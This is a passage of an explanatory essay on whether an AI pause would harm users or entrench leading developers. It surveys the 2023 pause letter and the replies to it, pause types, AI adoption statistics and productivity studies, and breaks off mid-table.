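# Rapid adoption of AI tools: its benefits and harms, and whether a pause would entrench early leaders

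## What the two claims say

An AI pause is a temporary halt to some part of the development or use of artificial intelligence. People have proposed many versions since 2023, and most target frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train these models by running a very large computation over text and other data, then release them to customers as chatbots, coding assistants or components of other software.

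Two claims recur in arguments against a pause. The adoption claim is that the rapid spread of AI tools does more good than harm, so anything that slows it leaves the public worse off. The lock-in claim is that a pause would entrench whoever is ahead when it begins. A person can hold either claim without the other, and both depend heavily on what the pause would stop.

### The 2023 letter and the first replies

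The dispute goes back to *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. They asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, developers would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The request did not cover existing products, and the signatories looked forward to an "AI summer" in which people would enjoy the systems they already had. The online version lists 31,810 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's count. The security news site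 CyberScoop later noted that the leading companies did not heed the letter.

Objections came within about two weeks. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) predicted that a slowdown would politicise AI, damage American security and drain talent from innovative companies. He also asked what proof would ever allow work to resume, and thought politicians might extend the delay indefinitely.

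On 6 April, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) published a fuller reply, *Stop the AI Pause* (2023), by Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole. The three think-tank researchers had served on an AI commission of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. At the Cleveland Clinic, the commission had heard about AI that detects strokes, heart attacks and cancers early, and the three warned that a pause might delay or prevent such advances. They thought civil rights law, consumer protection and product recalls could probably manage many of the harms. They also worried that a halt by the United States alone might erode its advantages over China.

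The Chamber group wrongly described the letter as a call to freeze "deployment and research". Six days earlier, the Future of Life Institute had explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause did not extend to systems already on the market. A hospital could have kept using its stroke-detection software throughout the six months. The Chamber group has a better case on applications such as controlling fusion reactors, which might need stronger models than those of 2023. But the group also wrote that many such applications would take years to develop and adopt anyway, and it is hard to know how much a six-month gap in training would delay their eventual use.

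By the autumn, people disagreed about what a pause meant. Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate among people who all thought AI was dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorts them into five camps. None of them defended the simple six-month pause. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so the pause might not stop anything. Chips would also keep improving during it, so AI might advance suddenly when it ended. Supporters of a "surgical" pause wanted to wait until just before dangerous systems arrived, then stop for as long as the lead over rivals allowed, such as a little under two years if China were two years behind. David Manheim proposed an agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, with a pause until it was running. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, which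 might gain a few decades.

The fifth camp wanted no pause. Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued that a halt would leave safety researchers with only weak models to study, push AI development into countries with looser rules, and raise the chance of a sudden jump that puts immense power in a few hands. Manheim was most surprised by how misleading the vocabulary had been. He thought many opponents were attacking something that supporters had never wanted.

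### Three kinds of pause

Three definitions clear up most of that confusion. A training pause halts or caps the training of models stronger than a set level, while existing models stay in use. A release pause halts the release of new models to customers, whether or not training continues. A use restriction is a rule that bans or limits the use of existing AI tools by people and firms.

Take an accounting firm with forty staff, ten of whom use a chatbot to draft letters to clients and check spreadsheets.

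| | Training pause | Release pause | Use restriction (a full ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten keep using the chatbot | Yes | Yes | No |
| Their colleagues start using it | Yes | Yes | No |
| The firm gets a stronger model | Only if the developer had already trained one | No | No |
| The developer trains stronger models | No | Yes | Yes |

For illustration, suppose ten staff use the chatbot when the pause begins, ten more take it up during the pause, and each user saves three hours a week. The firm's weekly saving then doubles from 30 hours to 60 without a new model. If a better model had arrived and saved each of the twenty users four hours, the total would have been 80. The training pause therefore reduces the firm's saving by 20 hours a week, while a ban would eliminate all 80.

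So a training pause forgoes only the extra value of newer models, because existing tools keep spreading. But that loss is larger if newer models would also attract new users. If the better model would also have been useful to the twenty staff who find today's chatbot useless, the firm would have saved 160 hours, 100 more than it saves under the pause. In general the loss is $n_1v_1 - n_0v_0$, where $n$ is the number of users, $v$ is the value to each, and the subscripts mark the newer and the older model. Its size depends on whether the people who have not adopted AI are waiting for better tools or are just slow to adopt it.

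Existing models also improve a little without any new training. Belrose pointed out that language models do much better when they can generate several ideas, compare them and check their own work, which cheaper chips make affordable. She counted this as a flaw in pause proposals, though it benefits the accounting firm.

A release pause can affect customers much more than the developer. The developer keeps training models and its staff can use the stronger ones, while customers face a bigger jump in capability when the pause ends.

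Actual proposals mix these types. The "Halt" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a global moratorium on dangerous development and deployment, so it would also restrict use if regulators judged a model already in service to be dangerous. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing, describes one version of a pause that would also cover the hardware most useful for large training runs and some new algorithms, and that might last for decades with small steps forward in between. Over decades, the "extra value of newer models" could be most of the value there is, in which case the arithmetic above would no longer be reassuring.

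A pause also requires someone to decide which models it covers. The Future of Life Institute suggested measuring a model's power by the total computation in its training run. Belrose expected developers to find loopholes, for instance by building models with fewer parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) than GPT-4 and using them more efficiently.

### The adoption claim in premises

1. AI tools raise output and welfare.
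2. Faster spread brings those gains sooner.
3. The harms that faster spread adds are smaller than the gains.
4. Therefore faster spread does more good than harm.

As an argument against a pause, this is incomplete without the premise that the pause would slow the spread of AI tools. A ban on use would do so by definition, but a training pause would do so only to the extent that people are waiting for better tools. The 2023 critics mostly took that premise for granted.

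The stated premises are also open to doubt. Output and welfare can diverge. For example, an hour saved on a tax letter adds to the firm's output only if the accountant does something useful with it. Getting the benefits sooner also doesn't necessarily make them larger. If everyone would eventually adopt the tools anyway, adopting them a year earlier is worth roughly one year of benefits, unless early use changes the long-term outcome. As for harms, a firm that buys a chatbot weighs its own costs but has little reason to weigh external costs, which fall on people who neither chose the tool nor sold it. A tool's popularity therefore can't establish the third premise.

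The Future of Life Institute wrote that AI systems "of any capacity" create harms, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to labour. A training pause leaves the tools behind those harms in use, which is awkward for the letter's supporters too.

### The lock-in claim in premises

1. When the pause begins, some developers, firms and countries are ahead.
2. Without a pause, the others would catch up.
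3. The pause stops the process by which they catch up.
4. Nothing restarts that process afterwards.
5. Therefore the lead becomes lasting.

Few people would dispute the first premise. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds that the supply chain, the economics of development and the industry's "bigger-is-better" approach all give incumbents a clear advantage. But the same analysis weakens the next premise, that a pause would take away followers' chance to catch up. CSET's researchers expected the industry to become less competitive over time even without a pause. If followers are already falling behind, a pause can't be the reason they lose their chance, so the lock-in claim has to mean that a pause would make the lead last longer than it otherwise would.

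Whether a pause stops anyone from catching up depends on whom it binds. A cap set at the level of today's best models would restrict the developers at that level while letting everyone else train up to it. The Future of Life Institute described its own proposal as addressing "a very small pool of actors". In 2023, the usual complaint was that a pause would make the leaders lose their lead, as critics such as the AEI group feared. The institute replied that six months was too short for others to catch up. Some pauses could entrench the leaders and others could erode their lead, but a single pause can't do both for the same pair of rivals.

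The claim seems stronger as an objection to rules that let incumbents keep what they have while newcomers wait for permission. Quintin Pope came closest to raising this worry in the autumn debate. According to Astral Codex Ten, he thought AI centralised power by default, opposed rules that would concentrate it in a few big, supposedly safer corporations, and would have supported rules that helped small laboratories catch up.

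### Who gains from which answer

Companies that sell AI earn more when it spreads quickly, so they benefit when people believe the adoption claim, whether or not it is true. The Chamber of Commerce represents businesses that sell AI and those that buy it. In its response (Richards, 2023), the Chamber called on policymakers to take a proactive role in developing governance.

Market leaders have mixed interests. A training pause costs them sales of their next model, but rules that burden newcomers protect sales of their current one. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace in September 2026, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, told them to go ahead and slow down, and to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). China called the idea a "Cold War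 tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*.

Challengers have the opposite incentive, since a cap that binds only the leaders gives everyone else time to close the gap. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and launched a rival developer, xAI, the same year. Emad Mostaque signed as head of Stability AI, which was also trying to catch up with OpenAI. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who wasn't selling a model, signed too. Motives don't make any premise false, but they are a reason to prefer evidence from people without a stake.

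### The comparison as four terms

Let $N$ be the net value of going ahead rather than pausing. Then

$$N = G - H - R + D$$

$G$ is the value of the gains that arrive sooner, and $H$ is the damage from the harms that arrive sooner. $R$ is the expected loss from any added risk of catastrophe, and is negative if pausing is riskier. $D$ is the value, positive or negative, of the change in how power and income are distributed. The adoption claim is about $G - H$, and the lock-in claim is about $D$. Someone could accept both and still favour a pause if $R$ is large enough.

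Evidence on $G$ comes from trials with workers, firms' records and national productivity statistics. A trial that compares people with and without a chatbot measures the benefits people would lose under a ban. Estimating the losses from a training pause requires measuring the difference between an older model and a newer one. Testing $H$ requires evidence on lost jobs, errors, fraud and dependence, and on whether people cope better with these when they have longer to adapt.

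There are no trials for $R$, only models and arguments, and their conclusions differ even in sign. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower six months behind. In its baseline, where AI's period of fastest improvement lasts 18 months at full speed, racing ends in a global catastrophe with 80% probability. A mutual 24-month pause that both sides honour lowers this to 6.7%. With a 36-month period of improvement, the figures are 87% and 26.1%. These levels depend on assumptions about hazard that the modellers fixed in advance, so the 80% is not a forecast. The model does show how much a pause could reduce the risk if the danger is that high and both sides comply.

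*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a pause in which researchers learn nothing about safety can raise or lower risk. If computing power also stops growing, the pause only adds risk, because the world spends extra months exposed to a model at the same level of danger. If computing power keeps growing, the laboratory restarts with more of it and spends less time in the later, dangerous stages. A pause of $\delta$ months from month $z$ gives up $e^{\gamma(z+\delta)} - e^{\gamma z}$ of research capacity, where $\gamma$ is the growth rate of computing power, and the laboratory must make that up before each later milestone. In the paper's example, the extra exposure during the pause and the time saved afterwards cancel out if the pause starts at month 12.8. A later start raises risk, presumably because fewer stages remain to speed through.

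This is close to the reverse of Belrose's argument. She assumed that chip performance per dollar would double every two and a half years, a sixteenfold gain over a ten-year pause, and feared the leap that would follow when developers could use the whole gain at once. The two arguments disagree about how danger depends on the speed of progress. If doubling the speed more than doubles the danger, catching up quickly after a pause could add risk, as she feared.

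Assessing $D$ requires evidence on how long early leads last and how earlier freezes affected competition. It also requires a judgement about how much a more even spread of power is worth, which data cannot settle. One result counts against the lock-in claim. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower needs 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause that both sides honour, but under six months after two years of the pause.

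## How AI tools spread and who uses them

A training pause would harm users more if the people who don't yet use AI are waiting for better tools. If they instead lack skills, an internet connection or an employer with a plan for using AI, stronger models wouldn't help them much.

### From access to reorganised work

A person first needs access, which means a device, a connection, a tool that works in their language and, in many jobs, the employer's permission. They then try the tool, often by typing a single question out of curiosity. Some people go on to use it regularly. The last and slowest step is to reorganise work around the tool. Ten of the accounting firm's forty staff use a chatbot regularly, but the firm still assigns, checks and bills work as it did before. It would reach the last step if, for example, it took junior staff off drafting and trained them to check drafts and talk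 to clients.

Economists often describe diffusion through a population with the logistic curve:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \kappa a(1-a)$$

Here $a$ is the share of people who have adopted and $t$ is time in years. In this model, people pick up a new tool from those who already use it, so growth depends on both the share of users ($a$) and the share of non-users ($1-a$). The constant $\kappa$ (kappa) sets the speed of adoption and equals the growth rate at the start, when almost everyone is a non-user. If $\kappa$ is 0.25, the number of users at first grows at a rate of 25% a year. Growth in percentage points peaks when half the population has adopted, then slows as non-users run out.

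Solving the equation gives a straight line for the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users:

$$\ln\frac{a}{1-a} = \kappa t + c$$

where $c$ depends on the starting point. At 10% adoption the ratio is 1/9, and at 90% it is 9. The time between the two is therefore

$$T = \frac{\ln 9 - \ln(1/9)}{\kappa} = \frac{2\ln 9}{\kappa} \approx \frac{4.39}{\kappa}$$

With a $\kappa$ of 0.5, that is just under nine years. Doubling $\kappa$ halves the time.

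The simple curve assumes that everyone eventually adopts and that $\kappa$ never changes. But a better model could raise $\kappa$ by giving users more to recommend, or it could persuade people who would never have adopted the old one. If newer models would do neither, a training pause wouldn't slow diffusion.

### Four ways to count users

Researchers count users through device telemetry (usage data that software sends back to its maker), household surveys, firm surveys and AI providers' records. These methods can produce very different counts of the same people. Suppose that, besides its ten regular users, the accounting firm has five staff who each tried a chatbot once last month on a home laptop. A firm survey records one "yes" for the whole firm. A household survey about AI at work finds ten users in forty. Telemetry counts fifteen. The provider's business records show ten users if the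 firm bought accounts for them, and none if they use personal accounts.

The American figures for late 2025 differ in just this way.

| Method | Who counts as an adopter | US figure |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry (Microsoft) | A person aged 15 to 64 who visited an AI tool | 28.3% |
| Household survey | A worker who uses generative AI for work | 41% |
| Household survey | An adult who uses generative AI outside work | 50% |
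| Firm survey (Census Bureau) | A firm that uses AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same survey, weighted by employment | As above, but large firms count for more | 32% |

### Microsoft's estimates for the world

Microsoft publishes the broadest international series on AI use. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 16.3% of the world's working-age population used AI in the second half of 2025 and 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. Microsoft released second-quarter figures on 21 September 2026, which put the share at 18.8%. 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reported them in Chinese, and the news site RYT9 (2026) reported them in Thai.

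| Share of people aged 15 to 64 | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United States | – | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |

These are modelled estimates. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft mainly observes visits on Windows desktops and tablets, then scales them up using each country's mix of devices, its mobile internet use and the share of users who send Microsoft data. Where most people go online by phone, the estimate depends more on the scaling than on observed visits. Countries with too little data get a regional average, and coverage is weak in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

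The threshold for adoption is also very low. One visit to any of 19 tools, such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, counts as much as daily use. But the list leaves out AI features inside other products, such as the summaries in search engines.

Taken at face value, the rise in global adoption from 15.1% to 18.8% over about a year fits a $\kappa$ of 0.26, at which going from 10% to 90% would take 17 years. South Korea's rise from about 26% to 40.6% in the same period fits a $\kappa$ of about 0.67, which would shorten that to six and a half years. But a year of data isn't enough to tell where either curve will flatten. If only half the world will ever adopt AI tools, the same global figures imply a $\kappa$ of 0.33 instead of 0.26.

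The gap in AI adoption between North and South, which Microsoft warns is widening, grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points over the year. In proportion, though, adoption grew almost equally, by 26% in the North and 24% in the South. When two populations adopt at similar rates from different starting points, the gap in percentage points widens at first, which doesn't show whether they will later converge.

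### American firms and workers

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. By July the figure was 21.7%, according to an analysis by the office-rental company WeWork that appears in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*.

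Older figures from this survey are much lower, mostly because the question's wording changed. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". Now it asks about "any of its business functions", so a bakery that uses a chatbot only for its advertising can say yes. Under the old wording, adoption grew by 3.9 percentage points in a year, or 68% (Federal Reserve, 2026), which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%. A few months later, 18% of firms said yes to the new question, so joining the two series would overstate the growth in adoption.

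Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. About 37% of firms with at least 250 employees use it, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, compared with roughly a fifth of the smallest firms, according to the data analyst Dror Poleg. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on a special supplement to the Census survey, finds rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. But among all firms that have adopted AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions.

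Firms in the supplement expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and by July it was close to that. The Federal Reserve found that expectations for the first half of 2025 had also come true. This is weak evidence that most new adopters are carrying out plans based on existing models rather than reacting to each release.

Workers are adopting AI tools ahead of their employers. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming ask Americans about their own use in the Real-Time Population Survey. Between August 2024 and November 2025, the share of workers using AI for work rose from 33% to 41%, and the share of adults using it outside work rose from 36% to 50%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) adds that work use grew most in the final quarter of that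 period.

Firms that report using AI employ only 32% of the workforce in the Census survey. Even if all their employees used it, nine percentage points of the 41% would remain unexplained. Some of the remaining workers probably use chatbots at firms that say they have no AI, and others work for employers the survey omits, such as governments.

The gap between Microsoft's 28.3% and the 50% in the household survey is harder to explain, because Microsoft counts even a single visit. People may overstate their use to interviewers, or count AI features that Microsoft doesn't track. Microsoft may also miss a lot of use on phones. Whatever the reason, growth within each series is more informative than the level.

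### Inside organisations that bought ChatGPT

Surveys also show little about what happens after a firm adopts AI. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *How Organizations Use AI*, using records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. They followed organisations that joined between January 2024 and March 2026. Three of the five researchers work at OpenAI, and the other two were paid OpenAI contractors.

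To compare workers, the study grouped users by job title, using 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations six months after adoption. To compare firms, it linked accounts to the finances of 417 listed American companies and compared these with 11,784 listings that had no matching account. Some of the companies without a matching account surely use a rival's product, so the comparison is between customers of one product and everyone else.

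The customers are much bigger than the other companies. Their median revenue was $2.3 billion in 2024, compared with $210 million, and they had a median of 2,934 employees, compared with 424. Even within an industry, a company in the top 5% by revenue was 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt the tool in a given year. After adopting, though, larger companies use it less per employee.

Adoption is also linked to how well organised a firm is, measured roughly by its accumulated spending on management, sales and administration up to 2021. Among firms of similar size and revenue per worker, those with twice as much accumulated spending per employee are 1.4 percentage points more likely to adopt. Outside technology and research-heavy industries, the estimate halves and is no longer statistically significant, so the link may be partly specific to technology companies.

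In the average firm, ChatGPT use extends well beyond engineers and other technical workers, who make up 11% of weekly users. Executives, founders and partners make up 9%. By seniority, managers and directors account for 24% of users and early-career workers for 7%, but the early-career users send eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same firm. OpenAI doesn't know how many people hold each kind of job, so it can't tell what share of junior staff use ChatGPT. In a given week, more than half of users write documents or technical text with ChatGPT, and nearly half use it for technical digital work.

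The volume of text that ChatGPT Enterprise produced grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew fourfold at firms that were already customers in June 2025, so they account for about half the increase. Growth sped up in early 2026 at old and new customers alike, which suggests a common cause rather than each firm gradually learning to use the tool. Chatterji and colleagues don't identify the cause, but a new model or feature is an obvious candidate. If so, a training pause would have deprived even existing customers of some benefit. But newer models may also write longer answers, which would raise the volume of text without anyone relying on them more.

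Chatterji and colleagues warn against assuming that this growth has transformed how firms work. They treat generative AI as a general purpose technology, like the computer, which benefits firms only after they have found good uses for it, trained people and reorganised production. They base this view mostly on the history of earlier technologies. Their records contain messages, not finished work, output or new routines, so they can't show how many customers have taken these steps. The Census finding about three or fewer functions suggests that most haven't. So does a Microsoft survey of AI users described in Xinhua's *Singapore workers among world's most active AI users* (2026). Worldwide, 58% said they were producing work they couldn't have produced a year earlier, but only 26% thought their leaders were clearly aligned on AI strategy. Other evidence is needed to judge the effect on productivity.

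### What holds adoption back, and what a pause would change

The United States builds the best frontier models but ranks 21st in using them, 40 points behind the United Arab Emirates. Workers in both countries can use the same chatbots, so the gap must come mostly from something other than model quality. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* attributes the success of the Emirates, Singapore and other leaders to early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use of AI.

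Digital skills and internet connections explain much of the gap in AI use between the Global North and South. AI is used by 27.5% of people in the North and 15.4% in the South, a gap of about 12 percentage points. By Microsoft's figures, 70.1% of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2% in the South. If all AI users have these skills, 39% of skilled people use AI in the North and 32% in the South, which narrows the gap to about 7 points. A pause in training AI models would not prevent anyone from laying internet cables or teaching people to use computers.

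It also doesn't stop firms from putting their data in order, and there is causal evidence that such groundwork matters for AI adoption. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (Schubert, 2026) compared American firms that faced different levels of pressure during the pandemic to match the remote work offered by rivals in their local labour markets. A 10-percentage-point rise in the share of remote jobs in 2021–2022 raised the share of job adverts mentioning generative AI two years later by 0.4 percentage points. Remote work had pushed firms to hire technical and managerial staff and to invest in cloud systems and data, which they could then reuse for AI. Job adverts don't capture employees' unofficial use of chatbots, but they are a reasonable sign of what a firm has officially decided to do.

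Regulation and price would stay much as they are under a training pause. A hospital whose privacy rules forbid staff to paste patient records into a chatbot faces the same restriction whichever model is newest. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a free chatbot and an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and Microsoft found DeepSeek spreading quickly in Africa. A training pause wouldn't take that model away, though a restriction on use could.

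The effect of trust is less clear. An accountant who has caught a chatbot inventing a tax rule might come back for a more accurate model, and a pause would delay that. But positive attitudes towards AI don't guarantee high use. Microsoft cites strongly positive attitudes in Thailand, where the number of users grew quickly, yet only 13.4% of working-age Thais used AI in mid-2026.

Stronger models have most plausibly brought in new users by working better in their languages. AI use in South Korea rose by almost five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. If South Korea's $\kappa$ had matched the world's for those six months, about 0.18, the rise would have been just under two points. The other three points or so would be the combined effect of better Korean, government policy and popular new consumer features, all of which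 Microsoft credits.

For some languages, most of this gain has already happened. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. A pause would do more harm in places such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for models to learn from. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds lower adoption there even after adjusting for income and internet access. But if a pause capped models at the level of today's best, developers could still train weaker models that handle those languages better.

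## What AI tools do to the output of workers and firms

An AI tool that saves ten accountants three hours a week each on drafting letters doesn't by itself make their firm more productive. Letters are only part of the job, somebody has to check the drafts, and a partner may still have to sign every tax return. Each of these can shrink the gain, so a large gain on one task can be a small one for the firm.

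### From a faster task to a faster job

Suppose AI makes a share $s$ of someone's work $k$ times faster and leaves the rest alone. Work that used to take one hour now takes $1-s$ hours for the unchanged part and $s/k$ hours for the rest. The whole job therefore becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If an accountant spends 40% of her time on letters and AI makes her three times as fast at them, she does her whole job 1.36 times as fast. Even if the letters took no time at all, she would be only 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60% of her work would take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

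The formula is easy to misuse because $k$ has to account for all the time a task takes with AI. Say a letter takes the accountant 30 minutes by hand. With a chatbot, she spends two minutes on the prompt and eight checking and correcting the draft, so she finishes three times as fast. If she counts only the prompt, she will think she is fifteen times as fast and put the gain for her whole job at 1.6 instead of 1.36.

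A better model could help her in two ways. If it let her write letters six times as fast instead of three, she would do her whole job 1.5 times as fast as she did without AI, a 10% improvement on the old model. If it instead brought the same threefold gain to 60% of her work, she would do her job 1.67 times as fast, a 22% improvement. She would therefore lose more from a training pause if the next model could take on new kinds of work than if it only did the same work faster.

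### Trials of the early tools

The best-known studies tested models from before 2025. Their effect sizes are now history, though their designs are still useful.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied the rollout of an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents. According to the literature review in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), the agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 30% to 34%, while the most experienced gained little. Issues resolved per hour is a fairly direct measure of output, because a resolved issue is more or less what the company wants from a support agent, and there are few later steps where the gain could disappear.

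Results were similar for office work. In an online experiment by Noy and Zhang, 444 college-educated professionals wrote better and faster with ChatGPT. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster, but AI lowered their performance on tasks beyond those abilities.

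*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three randomised trials covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Developers with access to a tool that suggests code as they type completed 26% more tasks than those without it. Despite the large sample, the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points and a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%.

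### Why people misjudge the time they save

By contrast, AI slowed developers down in an early 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

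METR (2025) worried that people would read this result as proof that AI tools weren't useful in general. The trial covered a small group of people who knew their code well and used tools that are now almost two years old. The gap between the time people thought they saved and the measured effect is probably the more lasting result. It means that a survey of how much time people think they save may not even show correctly whether the tools speed them up or slow them down.

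One reason is that nobody sees how long the same task would have taken without AI. A developer has to guess, and may forget the time spent on prompts, waiting and corrections, like the accountant with her letters. Working with AI may also be less tiring, which is a benefit but isn't the same as being quicker.

People also change what they work on when they have AI tools. One participant in METR's later trial described issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The benefit of using AI on such an issue can be smaller than the 18-hour difference. If fixing the issue is worth only five hours of the developer's time, nobody would have fixed it without AI, so the benefit is three hours.

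Time measurements have also become less reliable. Some developers now start an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, and work on something else until it finishes. They told METR it was hard to say how long each task had taken.

### Willing users and missing tasks

In August 2025, METR began a new trial in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

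METR doesn't trust these figures and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

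Leaving out the tasks where AI helps most lowers the average saving that a trial measures. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 50% of the time on four of them and 5% on the other six, for an average saving of 23%. If he keeps the first four out of the trial, the researchers will measure 5%, which is accurate for the tasks he submitted but far too low for his job as a whole.

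Comparing users with non-users tends to produce the opposite error, overstating AI's effect. At one software company, the developers who adopted AI early had already been nearly two standard deviations more productive than their colleagues, so a simple comparison would have credited AI with a lead that predated it. The same problem affects any survey that finds better performance among workers who chose to use AI.

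This problem has no easy solution. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, which might persuade more people to give up AI for a while. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks, but then even more enthusiasts might refuse to join.

### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed study of a single firm examines the company with the productive early adopters. The company's chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the product.

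He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes fixed differences between people and anything that affected the whole company at once. It can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of working harder if a developer started both in the same month.

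The raw number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. The researchers' main estimate of AI's contribution is smaller, a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came with further use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But productive developers may use AI more, so buying more of it will not necessarily triple output.

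Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, put the gain at about 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate isn't statistically significant. He and colleagues think both are too low, because these methods count the surge of early 2026 as a general change over time instead of an effect of AI. That is plausible, but it leaves a wide range of possible gains for a company whose raw numbers doubled.

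Most of the evidence suggests that engineers did not split their work into smaller pieces to hit the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than routine maintenance. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure how useful the additional code was, and some of the bug fixes may have repaired mistakes in code that AI had written.

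The extra output also had to go through review. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left comments less often. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but problems such as code that nobody understands may take longer to appear.

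In terms of the formula, AI sped up writing code much more than checking it. The company then had people do less of the review so that it wouldn't hold up the work. This is a real gain in productivity if the dropped reviews were mostly a formality. But if they caught expensive mistakes or taught junior engineers how the system works, the company will face some of the consequences later.

Output per hour also excludes what firms spend on AI tools. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI coding tool, rose from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request increased more than tenfold. The amount per developer is still small next to an engineer's salary, but it affects a firm's profit.

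He and colleagues consider the company a favourable case because it put no limits on AI spending and encouraged people to experiment. They treat its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

### From written code to software that people use

A merged pull request isn't yet something a customer can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the gains beyond that stage, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. The researchers matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people whose AI use was undetected. Other changes between the two years could still look like effects of AI, so the researchers also tested their method on coding tools without AI.

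The tools came in three generations. The first, autocomplete, suggests code as the developer types. The second is agents that write and edit code while the developer works alongside them, and the third is agents that can work on a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
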